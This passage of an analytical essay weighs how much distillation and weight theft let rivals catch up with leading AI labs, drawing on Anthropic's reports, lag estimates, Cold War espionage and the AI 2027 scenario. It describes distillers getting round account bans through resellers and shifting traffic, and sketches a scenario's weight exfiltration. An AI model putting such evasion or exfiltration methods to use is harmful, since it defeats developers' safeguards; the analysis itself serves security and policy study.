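These handicaps add up. In a hypothetical case, the leader uses a new model privately for two months before releasing it. The rival then spends half a month collecting answers and two months training and testing its copy, which falls short of the original by a month and a half of progress. When the copy comes out, the rival is four months behind the leader's public models and six months behind its private ones. A thief who took the model file on the first day and needed two months to run it would be only two months behind.

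The distiller has one advantage over the thief because what it learns goes into its own model, which its engineers understand and can keep improving. Access to the leader's service also lets it use the leader's model for AI research without a break-in. According to Anthropic, the Chinese technology company Alibaba used Claude to study model architecture and to build training environments for its own models.

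### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed account of such copying. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that run large networks of false accounts. The campaigns focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

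MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges. Anthropic discovered its campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The MiniMax case is the most direct evidence that a copier follows each new model as it appears. It shows that a copier can start distilling a new model within a day, but not how long MiniMax needed to turn the new model's answers into a better model of its own. That second step probably accounts for most of the turnaround time.

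By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
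| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – | – |

According to Anthropic, the seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations.

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Collecting data is therefore not the slow part of copying a model. A company could repeat MiniMax's whole campaign in less than five days at Alibaba's peak of almost 3 million exchanges a day, or in about two weeks at DeepSeek's average rate.

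The counts cover only what Anthropic detected and could attribute, so their growth is hard to interpret. In an earlier letter to American lawmakers, reported by Lawfare, the company counted 28.8 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. If both counts are right and measure the same thing, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million a day from 5 June until the end of July. Either the campaign's daily rate more than tripled or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

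Blocking accounts interrupted the campaigns only briefly. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. These rivals rarely failed to get access, so how often they could copy something new depended mainly on how often the leader released a model.

### Accusations, denials and doubts

OpenAI made similar accusations in February 2026, when it wrote to a House of Representatives committee about DeepSeek's continuing attempts to distil models from OpenAI and other American laboratories (Defense One, 2026). OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024.

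On 30 September 2026, OpenAI said it had disrupted another campaign, which went back to July and involved more than 15,000 users. OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

The US government joined in on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing mostly China-based actors of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memorandum named no companies. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In September, the National Security Agency and other agencies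 accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. The Straits Times reports in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, did not immediately respond to a later accusation. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai calls the accusations a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

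Others object that the accusers have little right to complain, because American laboratories trained their own models on text scraped from the internet. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, places the dispute in a long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Whether the complaint is fair does not affect how much a distiller gains.

The more relevant doubt is about the size of the effect. Wildeford and Bearman want the US government to sanction the companies, yet they acknowledge that how much capability was transferred is unclear and disputed. One reader complained that they had described a grave threat to the industry and then admitted in a single sentence that nobody knows its impact. Just Security also concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any particular campaign.

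The evidence that the campaigns took place is fairly strong. Several developers and government agencies have reported them, and Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular employees. But Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, and nobody has published server logs that an outsider could check.

The evidence that the campaigns worked is much weaker. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own experiments, in which distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. Anthropic does not quantify the improvements, and a Chinese laboratory using different methods might get more or less from the same data.

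### How far behind the followers are

If the copying works, the accused companies should trail the leaders by less than they otherwise would. Estimates of the lag differ, partly because they are based on different models and tasks.

| What the estimate compares | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open models and the frontier, Epoch AI's earlier estimate | Epoch Capabilities Index | About 3 months |
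| Best open and closed models since January 2026, Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models since 2023, Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5, CAISI | CAISI's own selection, some of it unpublished | 8 months |

The first two estimates are shorter than the third partly because they always use the best open model, whichever country it comes from. The seven-month average also goes back to 2023. The two rows for open models suggest that the lag has grown by a month, but the index can't reliably detect so small a change.

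The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the lag at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. This test is narrower than Epoch's index, and the lag may be different for other skills. A company that works hard on cybersecurity could be close to the leader there and far behind in biology or mathematics.

Broader estimates often don't specify tasks. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, put the United States' lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The same article cites Stanford University's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, puts American models at least several months ahead.

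All of these comparisons depend on what each side has made available. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might have very good models that it keeps private. Anthropic says Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open releases. If their best models stay closed, the lag of their open models will overstate how far behind China is.

### Why a steady lag fits both explanations

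In Gan's equation, many mixes of copying and independent research can produce the same steady lag, so even a very precise measurement of the lag could not show how much a rival copies. China's shortage of chips does not settle the question either. Just Security cites an estimate that the United States controls about 74 percent of the world's most advanced AI computing power and China about 14 percent. Chinese companies should struggle to keep pace by themselves with less than a fifth as much, and the Brookings Institution has suggested that distillation may partly explain how they keep up. But Chinese companies have also used smuggled chips and data centres abroad. A US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Some of what looks like the effect of copying could be the effect of chips that the estimate missed.

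Anthropic's essay also treats distillation and the evasion of export controls together, arguing that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both. That would be 5 to 17 months longer than the average lag of seven months. Even if the forecast is right, readers cannot tell from it how much of the gain would come from stopping distillation.

The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much distillation shortens the lag. Anthropic's count was nearly twelve times higher in September than in February, while Epoch's estimate of the lag for open models rose from about three months to four. The lag should have shrunk if more distillation always shortened it. However, the frontier was also moving, the companies may have needed more data just to keep up, and models trained on the summer's exchanges might not have come out yet. The lag could have been even longer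 without the copying.

A controlled experiment would be more informative. A developer could train the same base model twice, once with a large set of answers from a leading model and once without, and compare the two scores on Epoch's index. At the present pace, a difference of 3.5 points would equal three months of progress. The experiment would show how much distillation can add to that base model, though a stronger one might gain less from the same answers.

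### Looking for a change after lost access

A sudden loss of access would show whether a rival had relied on copying or on its own research, because only a rival that relied on copying would start to fall behind. One possible date for such a test is 12 October 2026, when Anthropic published *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*. It reports early evidence suggesting that new safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent.

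Any effect would take time to appear. If distillation supplies a fixed share of a rival's progress, and it all stops at once with nothing to replace it, the rival's lag grows each month by that share of a month. The uncertainty in Epoch's score for a single leading model is about 3.25 points either way, or 2.8 months of progress. The table shows how long the added lag would take to exceed that uncertainty.

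| Share of the rival's progress from distillation | Added lag after six months | Months until the added lag exceeds 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.2 months | 14 |
| 50 percent | 3 months | 5.6 |
| 80 percent | 4.8 months | 3.5 |

The rival would also have models already in training on the older data. If those took two months to finish, a 50 percent share would become visible only seven or eight months after the cut, which would be late spring of 2027 for a cut in October 2026. A 20 percent share could stay hidden for more than a year. Comparing many models would shorten the wait, but the lag of Chinese models has varied so much that an increase of two or three months could easily have another cause.

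A comparison between companies would be more convincing than a single trend. By Anthropic's counts, Alibaba collected about 80 times as many exchanges a day as Xiaomi. If Alibaba fell behind after the cut and Xiaomi didn't, a general change in the pace of the frontier could not explain the difference, though a new chip shortage at Alibaba could.

The test also requires that the rivals really lost access, which is doubtful. According to IBTimes UK, The Information reported, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences, and relied heavily on Astra's answers to train their latest models. Nobody has confirmed this publicly. Anthropic acknowledges that distillers spread their traffic over several providers, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. If one leader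 blocks the rivals and another equally good one doesn't, their lag may hardly change, however much they depend on copying.

A steady lag after October 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that Chinese companies can keep pace without copying. A growing lag would be stronger evidence that they can't, especially if it grew most at the companies that had copied most.

### Models that outsiders can't reach

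When a leader delays releasing a model, it can also unintentionally test whether a rival is distilling its models or doing its own research. Suppose the leader finishes a model in month 0 but releases it in month 6. A distiller that needs four months after release matches it in month 10. A rival whose own research runs four months behind the leader's matches it in month 4, before any outsider can query the model.

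If a rival matched a model before it had access to the model's outputs, it can't have distilled that model, but it might not have worked alone. It could have stolen the weights or some of the insights behind them, or distilled a comparable model from another company. If the rival matched the model only after gaining access to its outputs, that would suggest it needed them, unless its own research had slowed down in the meantime.

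A withheld model can show whether a rival depends on copying only if the leader holds it back for longer than the rival's usual lag and no other company releases anything similar. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, but by July it also had Claude Fable 5 on general sale. If Fable 5 was about as capable, outsiders lacked access to that level of capability for roughly three months. That is less than a typical Chinese lag, so even a fully independent rival would not have been expected to match Mythos Preview in that time.

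Distilling a weaker public model could also bring a rival closer to a private one. Anthropic told lawmakers that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach Mythos Preview's level in cybersecurity sooner, although Alibaba had targeted other models. The rival would still have to make the rest of the progress itself.

### Which skills improve, and when

The pattern of a rival's strengths might reveal more about copying than its overall lag does. A company that collected answers mainly about coding should come closer to the leader in coding than in skills it didn't target. But customers also pay for coding, so the company would probably have its own researchers work on it too. Anthropic also reports that distilled reasoning improves performance in areas the collected answers barely cover, which would make the pattern harder to see.

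According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. The US government's AI testing centre later rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable open model in cybersecurity so far, CNN Chile reports. GLM-5.3 may have learned enough from the other American model to earn that rating, or its skill may come mostly from Zhipu's own research. Imitation alone would be an unlikely explanation if GLM-5.3 had clearly beaten every model it could have learned from, but the rating compares it only with other open models.

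The timing of a rival's improvements could also help show whether it is distilling, because leading models come out at irregular intervals. A distiller's improvements should follow those releases, so a long pause by the leader should lead to a long pause by the rival a few months later. An independent laboratory would have no reason to follow the leader's timetable. MiniMax's switch within a day shows that at least one company's data collection closely followed the leader's releases. To find out whether its models did too, researchers would need to know when MiniMax finished them, since a company can delay a release for commercial reasons.

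## What earlier espionage did to technological gaps

Nobody knows how much Chinese developers have gained by copying American models, because the copying is recent and the companies keep their records private. The effects of older thefts are easier to judge. The Soviet Union copied an American bomber, spent two decades copying IBM's computers, and built its first atomic bomb with help from spies. East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept a database of what its informants reported, and economists later compared it with the country's industrial statistics.

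In all these cases the thief still had to manufacture something after the theft. A rival with a stolen weights file only has to run it, so the delays of the 1940s don't apply to AI, though the reasons for them sometimes do.

### One captured bomber

The B-29 was the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War. On 29 July 1944 a damaged one landed in Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria, and three more soon came down in Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had asked for 120 B-29s and received none, so it kept these aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev in June 1945 to copy the bomber exactly and gave him two years.

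Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart and measured, weighed and photographed thousands of pieces. They kept a second for reference and used a third for test flights. They had to convert every dimension to metric and work out what the plastics and lubricants were made of. Soviet mills couldn't roll aluminium to American thicknesses, so the engineers had to decide for each part whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would do. The copy, the Tu-4, came within one percent of its planned weight, though it had Soviet engines and cannon.

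| Date | Soviet copy | Months since capture | American bombers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1944 | First B-29 captured | 0 | B-29 in combat for under two months |
| June 1945 | Stalin's order | 11 | B-29 in mass use against Japan |
| May 1947 | First flight | 34 | The much larger B-36 flying since 1946 |
| 1948 | First aircraft in service | About 4 years | B-36 entering service |
| Mid-1949 | Fully operational | About 5 years | The B-47, a jet, in flight tests since 1947 |

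Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* gives both service dates. The Soviet Union had a working fleet of B-29 copies five years after the Americans first flew the B-29 in combat, and by then the United States was replacing its own. This is the result to expect from a single theft when the copy takes a long time to build.

The Tu-4 was still worth having. Tupolev's own bomber was behind schedule and lacked essential navigation equipment, and the aviation historian Walter Boyne, who wrote the magazine article, thinks that without the copy the Soviet Union could not have delivered its atomic bombs for many years. A Tu-4 dropped one in a test in October 1951. It didn't matter much for this purpose that the Americans had a better bomber. An AI model may also be good enough for a particular military or criminal purpose long after the leader has replaced it, and the calendar lag doesn't measure this.

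Most of the five years went into manufacturing, which a thief of model weights can skip. But Boyne credits the project with modernizing Soviet industry, from the design bureaus down to the smallest parts suppliers, because hundreds of factories had to learn to make things they had never made. In the earlier arithmetic, the theft raised *r*, the pace at which the thief could build on what it had stolen.

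Engineers learn much less from copying an AI model's file than from copying a bomber. They would learn how to run the leader's model, and perhaps something about its design, but not necessarily how to train one. The gain from a single theft should therefore arrive much sooner for an AI model than for a bomber, but there is less reason to expect it to last.

### Copying IBM's computers, one family after another

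In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of large and small computers that could all run the same programs. The Soviet Union had several computer families, but they couldn't run each other's programs and there was little software for any of them. At the end of 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies agreed to build a common family compatible with IBM's. They worked from manuals, stolen documents, and machines they had obtained despite Western export controls.

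Much of the attraction was software, because an IBM-compatible computer could run programs that IBM and its customers had already written, and these could be copied almost for free.

| IBM family | First deliveries | First Soviet-bloc copies | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 | 1965 | About 1972 | 7 years |
| System/370 | 1971 | Late 1970s | 6 to 8 years |

These dates are approximate because each family included many models released in different years. The lag in years stayed roughly the same from one generation to the next, which is consistent with the formula for continuous copying. It was longer than the interval between IBM's families, so the copiers never caught up. IBM announced System/370 in June 1970, half a year after the Soviet Union and its allies had agreed to copy System/360.

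The decision ended most development of the Soviet Union's own Minsk and Ural families. Sergei Lebedev, the country's leading computer designer, had opposed it. His BESM-6, which went into production in the late 1960s, was an original design and one of the faster computers in Europe. Copying clearly made it harder to return to independent designs, because once offices across the bloc had programs written for IBM's architecture, they would have had to rewrite them. The evidence doesn't establish that copying ruined a promising industry, since Soviet factories made unreliable components and a domestic design would have had to use the same ones.

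East Germany was an important partner in this work and was copying IBM before the agreement. By 1970 its engineers had reverse engineered more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. In a news story quoted by OODA Loop, the historian Kristie Macrakis counts the 360 among the early successes of East German espionage. She thinks the espionage stalled in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the country tried to make its own advanced memory chips.

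Records of that attempt show that stealing technology could be slow even for a well-connected thief. In November 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the spies for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. They delivered a sample in June 1988 and the production technology that September, almost two years after the request, and the company then had to manufacture the chip.

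A rival that continuously steals AI models might be in a similar position. The Soviet bloc could copy IBM's programs perfectly, but it couldn't make the computers as well or as soon. A Chinese developer with a stolen model and too few chips would have a milder form of the same problem, because it could run the model on whatever suitable chips it had. The Soviet bloc had to build a new computer before it could run IBM's programs at all.

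### The secrets of the atomic bomb

Soviet spies gathered ideas, measurements and drawings from the atomic bomb projects over several years, which resembles stealing algorithmic insights over time more than stealing a model. Reports on the British project reached Moscow in 1941. In June 1945, a few weeks before the Americans tested the plutonium bomb, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, handed over a description of it. The first Soviet bomb followed that design.

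| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 years |
| First atomic bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| First test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |

Some Soviet scientists knew in 1945 how the American bomb worked, but the Soviet Union still took four years to build one. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which implies a saving of roughly one and a half to three years.

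Historians disagree about how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project mainly because design was only one of the jobs. The Soviet Union also had to find uranium, refine it, and build reactors to turn some of it into plutonium, and its first production reactor started up only in 1948. If the bomb would have had to wait for plutonium anyway, a faster design saved little time. The spies helped more if their reports also kept the project from choosing the wrong reactor or the wrong way of separating materials. Each historian's estimate therefore depends on what they think was holding the project up in each year.

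Secrecy also reduced the value of the information. Few Soviet scientists were allowed to see it, and those who saw it feared it might be false, so they had to have much of the work repeated. The Soviet Union would have had some of the information even without spies, because in August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of its project that explained in general terms which methods had worked.

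The lag didn't grow after the Soviet Union lost Fuchs, its best-known source. He left Los Alamos in 1946, and British police arrested him in early 1950. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that was lighter than its first and had a higher yield. By the time of the hydrogen bomb, the lag had shrunk by a year. Fuchs had also passed on some early ideas about hydrogen bombs, but Soviet physicists were excellent and had by then built up their own experience.

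A four-year lag still left a very large gap in weapons. In 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union about five. For AI, chips take the place of uranium. A rival with stolen insights but few chips might train one good model but be unable to run it at anything like the leader's scale. The rival would also have to repeat the work, as the Soviets did, but this should be easier because a developer can often test a training technique on a small model in days.

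### What the Stasi's database shows

None of these three cases can show what would have happened without the spies. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) partly gets around this problem by comparing many industries. It uses the database of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which was part of the Stasi. The database survived the end of the regime by luck.

The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that arrived between 1968 and 1989, with the date, source and keywords for each. There were 2,968 informants. The median informant delivered four items, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344. The economists used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors. About 100,000 of these concerned computers and electronics, three times as many as the next largest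 sector, chemicals.

They then measured total factor productivity in each sector on both sides of the border. This is the output that workers and capital don't explain, and economists use it as a rough indicator of technology. They tested whether the gap between West and East narrowed more in a sector over the three years after a large inflow of stolen information than after a small one. They adjusted for differences between sectors and years, the number of patent applications on each side, and the initial size of the gap.

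An inflow one standard deviation larger, or 1.4 more items per million euros of output, reduced the productivity gap between East and West Germany by 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) reports the figure from the later published version as 7.3.

The correlation might arise because the Stasi sent its spies to sectors where East Germany was about to catch up anyway. The economists therefore looked separately at inflows from informants who were already in place in 1970, and at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Some of these informants had presumably stopped for reasons unrelated to East German plans, such as retiring or losing their jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate. The second suggests that East German industries did worse when they lost a good source. It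 is close to the most informative test for AI distillation, which would be a sudden loss of access. The test is imperfect because West German counterintelligence might have been most active in the sectors that were advancing fastest.

As a further check, the study compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries, which East Germany's stolen information should not have helped. The information had no measurable relation to these countries' productivity, except for a weak result in the opposite direction for Luxembourg.

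### Twenty years of theft and still far behind

In total, espionage narrowed the productivity gap between West and East Germany modestly. In 1989 West German industry was on average 2.89 times as productive as East German industry. The working paper's estimates imply that the ratio would have been about 3.07 without espionage, making East German industry about 6 percent less productive relative to the West.

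The published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), puts this loss at 13.3 percent. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) gives the same result as a gain, with productivity about 15 percent higher than it would have been without the espionage. The estimate more than doubled between two versions of the study, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact number. But even the higher figure is small compared with a gap of nearly three to one.

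Electronics, the sector the Stasi targeted most, is the best comparison with AI because the technology was changing quickly. There the working paper finds that the productivity gap widened despite the theft:

| Electronics and computers | West German productivity relative to East German |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 4.8 times |
| 1989 | 5.2 times |
| 1989, estimated without espionage | 6.6 times |

Theft slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the invented example, the rival that steals half of the leader's insights each month also keeps falling behind, but more slowly than it would without theft. In the news story quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson calls espionage a way to keep up but "not a strategy to become a world leader."

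The information was also very uneven in value. From 1980 the Stasi graded what it received, and it rated only 2.8 percent of the graded items "very valuable". These items had by far the largest effect on productivity, while the far more numerous items of average value had no effect that the economists could detect. Items graded as low in value seem to have helped somewhat, so either the grades or the economists' method is unreliable. In the last years of the programme, evaluators typically took about four months to assess an item after it arrived, and they still had to pass it on to an enterprise that could use it.

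This suggests that the number of documents stolen is a poor measure of what a thief of AI insights gains. The thief also needs people who can tell which documents matter. AI developers should at least be able to judge this faster, because they can try out a technique instead of asking an official to grade it.

### Theft helped most where the thief was already good

Glitz and Meyersson also divided their observations into quarters by how far behind East Germany was at the start. The same amount of stolen information helped sectors much more if they were close to the West German level.

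| East German position at the start | Narrowing of the gap per extra item per million euros of output, in log points |
|---|---|
| Closest quarter | 38.8 |
| Second quarter | 12.8 |
| Third quarter | 6.5 |
| Furthest quarter | 3.2, not distinguishable from zero |

(For small changes, a log point is about one percent.) This is probably because engineers who almost know how to make something can use a missing detail at once, while engineers who are far behind can't do much with it. Studies of ordinary research spending have tended to find the opposite, with higher returns further from the frontier.

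This is further evidence for the logistic version of diffusion, in which a follower that is too far behind can't use what it learns. It doesn't refute Gan's equation, because a distant follower has more left to learn, and many less useful ideas might still add up to a lot. But it suggests that stolen insights would help a company like DeepSeek or Moonshot, a few months behind, more than a country starting from nothing. Stolen model weights would help the country more, provided it had the chips and a few good engineers.

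### What theft did to the thief's own research, and to the victim's

East German patent applications fell where more stolen information came in. By the working paper's estimate, the same increase of 1.4 items per million euros of output cut applications by about half their average level. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, and a company that builds on stolen designs may have good reasons not to apply for them. Still, the finding agrees with Macrakis's account of an East German industry that put its effort into stealing technology and neglected its own.

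East Germany did less research of its own because of the theft, which cancelled part of the gain. If it had kept up its own patenting, espionage would have improved its relative productivity by about a third more than it did. This supports the idea that a follower with a good source lets its own research decline, which would leave it worse off if it lost access.

Scholars disagree about whether the programme succeeded. Macrakis judged it a failure because the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that research needs. The historian Jonathan Zatlin, in *Out of Sight*, follows one of East Germany's most capable spies, Gerhardt Ronneberger, and argues that the Stasi was better at collecting observations than at understanding them. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. Glitz and Meyersson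 call the East German programme a success because productivity rose once all the stolen information is taken into account. In a rough comparison that they say calls for caution, they put the benefit in 1988 at about 7.3 billion West German marks, while the foreign intelligence service's whole operating budget was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German ones. These views can be reconciled, since a programme can repay its budget many times over and still leave the country far behind.

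Theft can also narrow a gap by slowing the leader. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American firms, four fifths of them for China's benefit. Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending had fallen by about 40 percent compared with similar firms. Firms saw no such fall after failed attempts, which makes it more likely that the theft itself did the damage. Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China gained a larger share of export markets as a result.

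East German espionage had no measurable effect on West German productivity, probably because the two countries' firms hardly competed for customers. AI companies do compete, so the American result may be the better guide. But the draft also finds that revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology stays valuable for a long time. Leading AI companies spend heavily on research and replace their products every few months, so they should suffer less from any one theft, though they would lose that protection if someone stole every model.

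### Are complex products too hard to copy?

The bomber took five years to copy, and later weapons were far more complicated. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that complexity has made imitation steadily harder. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. A century later, China was struggling to build fighter jets that could rival America's, even though it had modern communications, foreign suppliers and cyber-espionage.

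According to a 2019 article in The Washington Post, China had not managed to make reliable and powerful turbofan engines for its most advanced fighters because it had not mastered the materials and processes. A deviation of a tenth of a millimetre can matter in such an engine. A War on the Rocks article by the same writers adds that a very small flaw can make a whole aircraft fail or expose it to enemy countermeasures. Blueprints don't solve this, since much of the necessary skill exists only in the experience of the people who make the parts.

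Stolen information can be decisive near the end of a project. Engineers on the F-117, an American stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10 percent of the work accounted for 40 percent of the cost. A country that has already done the rest might need only the recipe for one material to finish. This fits the East German finding that theft helped most in the sectors closest to the technological frontier.

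The argument doesn't apply to stolen weights, even though frontier AI models are also extremely complex and few organisations can build one. A thief can copy the file exactly, without building anything like the original. Soviet engineers would have been in a similar position if they could have duplicated the captured B-29 by pressing a button, without knowing what its plastics were made of. They would still have needed fuel, crews and airfields, much as the thief needs chips, serving software and people who can use the model.

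The argument is much stronger for a rival that wants to train the next model itself. People learn to keep thousands of chips working together for months, and to notice early when a training run is going wrong, largely by doing the work. A stolen document that describes these skills may not be enough, just as a drawing of a turbine blade wasn't. Shorter insights, such as a better formula for mixing training data, should be easier to use. The chips are also hard to imitate, because they are among the most difficult objects in the world to manufacture. A rival that copies every model doesn't have to learn how to train one as long as its access lasts, but it can't get the leader's chips that way.

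## What scenarios and strategy games assume about repeated theft

No public record shows how long a rival could keep copying a leader's models. Forecasters have tried to estimate this by writing detailed scenarios, polling security specialists and running strategy games.

### One theft in February 2027

In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind the American leader, OpenBrain, in mid-2026. Chinese spies already pass on OpenBrain's research secrets, but the weights are much harder to steal. China's hackers expect to succeed perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They could steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk losing their chance. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

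After years of infiltration, the active part of the theft takes less than two hours. In the version on *AI 2027*'s website, the attackers use an insider's administrator access to copy about 4 percent of the model from each of roughly 25 servers. Each piece is about 100 GB and leaves the data centre in a couple of minutes. An AI that monitors OpenBrain's network notices the transfer, and the company alerts the White House.

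DeepCent takes about a month to get its chips working almost as efficiently as the Americans', using the stolen model to help solve the problems. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so the stolen version was current at the time of the theft, and the turnaround time is therefore roughly one month. DeepCent is two months behind in August and October, and three months behind in November.

### Half the speed, but only two months behind

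This result looks surprisingly good for DeepCent, which by August is advancing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. With *d* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, the earlier formula for a rival that builds on a stolen model gives a lag of 3.5 months in August and 5 months in November.

The formula is for a frontier that advances steadily, but OpenBrain is accelerating. To stay two months behind, DeepCent only has to move as fast as OpenBrain did two months ago. If OpenBrain doubles its pace every two months, DeepCent needs only half of OpenBrain's current pace.

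AI 2027's *Security Forecast* lists how many times faster AI makes research at OpenBrain and DeepCent. The lag in the last column is how long ago OpenBrain had DeepCent's speedup, assuming OpenBrain's speedup grew at a constant percentage rate between the listed dates.

| Date | OpenBrain's speedup | DeepCent's speedup | Ratio | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.1 | 7 months |
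| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 8 months |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 1 month |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.3 months |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 1.7 months |

By these figures, the theft cuts DeepCent's lag from eight months to one, and the lag is still under two months ten months later. But DeepCent falls further behind in capability because OpenBrain's speedup grows from 1.3 times DeepCent's to five times.

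The lag also stays short because one spy keeps passing algorithmic secrets to China, including the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, until China loses that source in August. *AI 2027* combines a one-off theft of weights with months of continuous theft of secrets, so it can't show how long the benefit of the stolen model alone would have lasted.

### Why DeepCent doesn't steal another model

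After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, and copying it out would now take more than three months. China could still mount a larger operation, with a billion-dollar budget and a thousand specialists, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would detect it in advance.

The *Security Forecast* puts OpenBrain at about level 4 out of 5 after these changes. At that level, a company has a 95 percent chance of stopping an ordinary state operation from stealing its weights within two months. Three independent attempts between May and December would have a 14 percent chance of at least one success. In the forecast, OpenBrain reaches level 5 at the end of the year, which is when it becomes protected against the most capable states' top-priority operations.

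A slow theft would also gain DeepCent nothing. Copying the file would take three months and getting it running would take another, so *d* would be at least four months, while DeepCent is only two months behind. By the time the copy worked, DeepCent's own models would be better. The writers gave this as one reason for including only one theft, though they found it a close decision.

The argument depends on DeepCent keeping up so well after the first theft. If it had fallen five months behind by November, as the simpler formula predicts, even a four-month-old copy would have cut its lag by a month.

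### The case for a second theft

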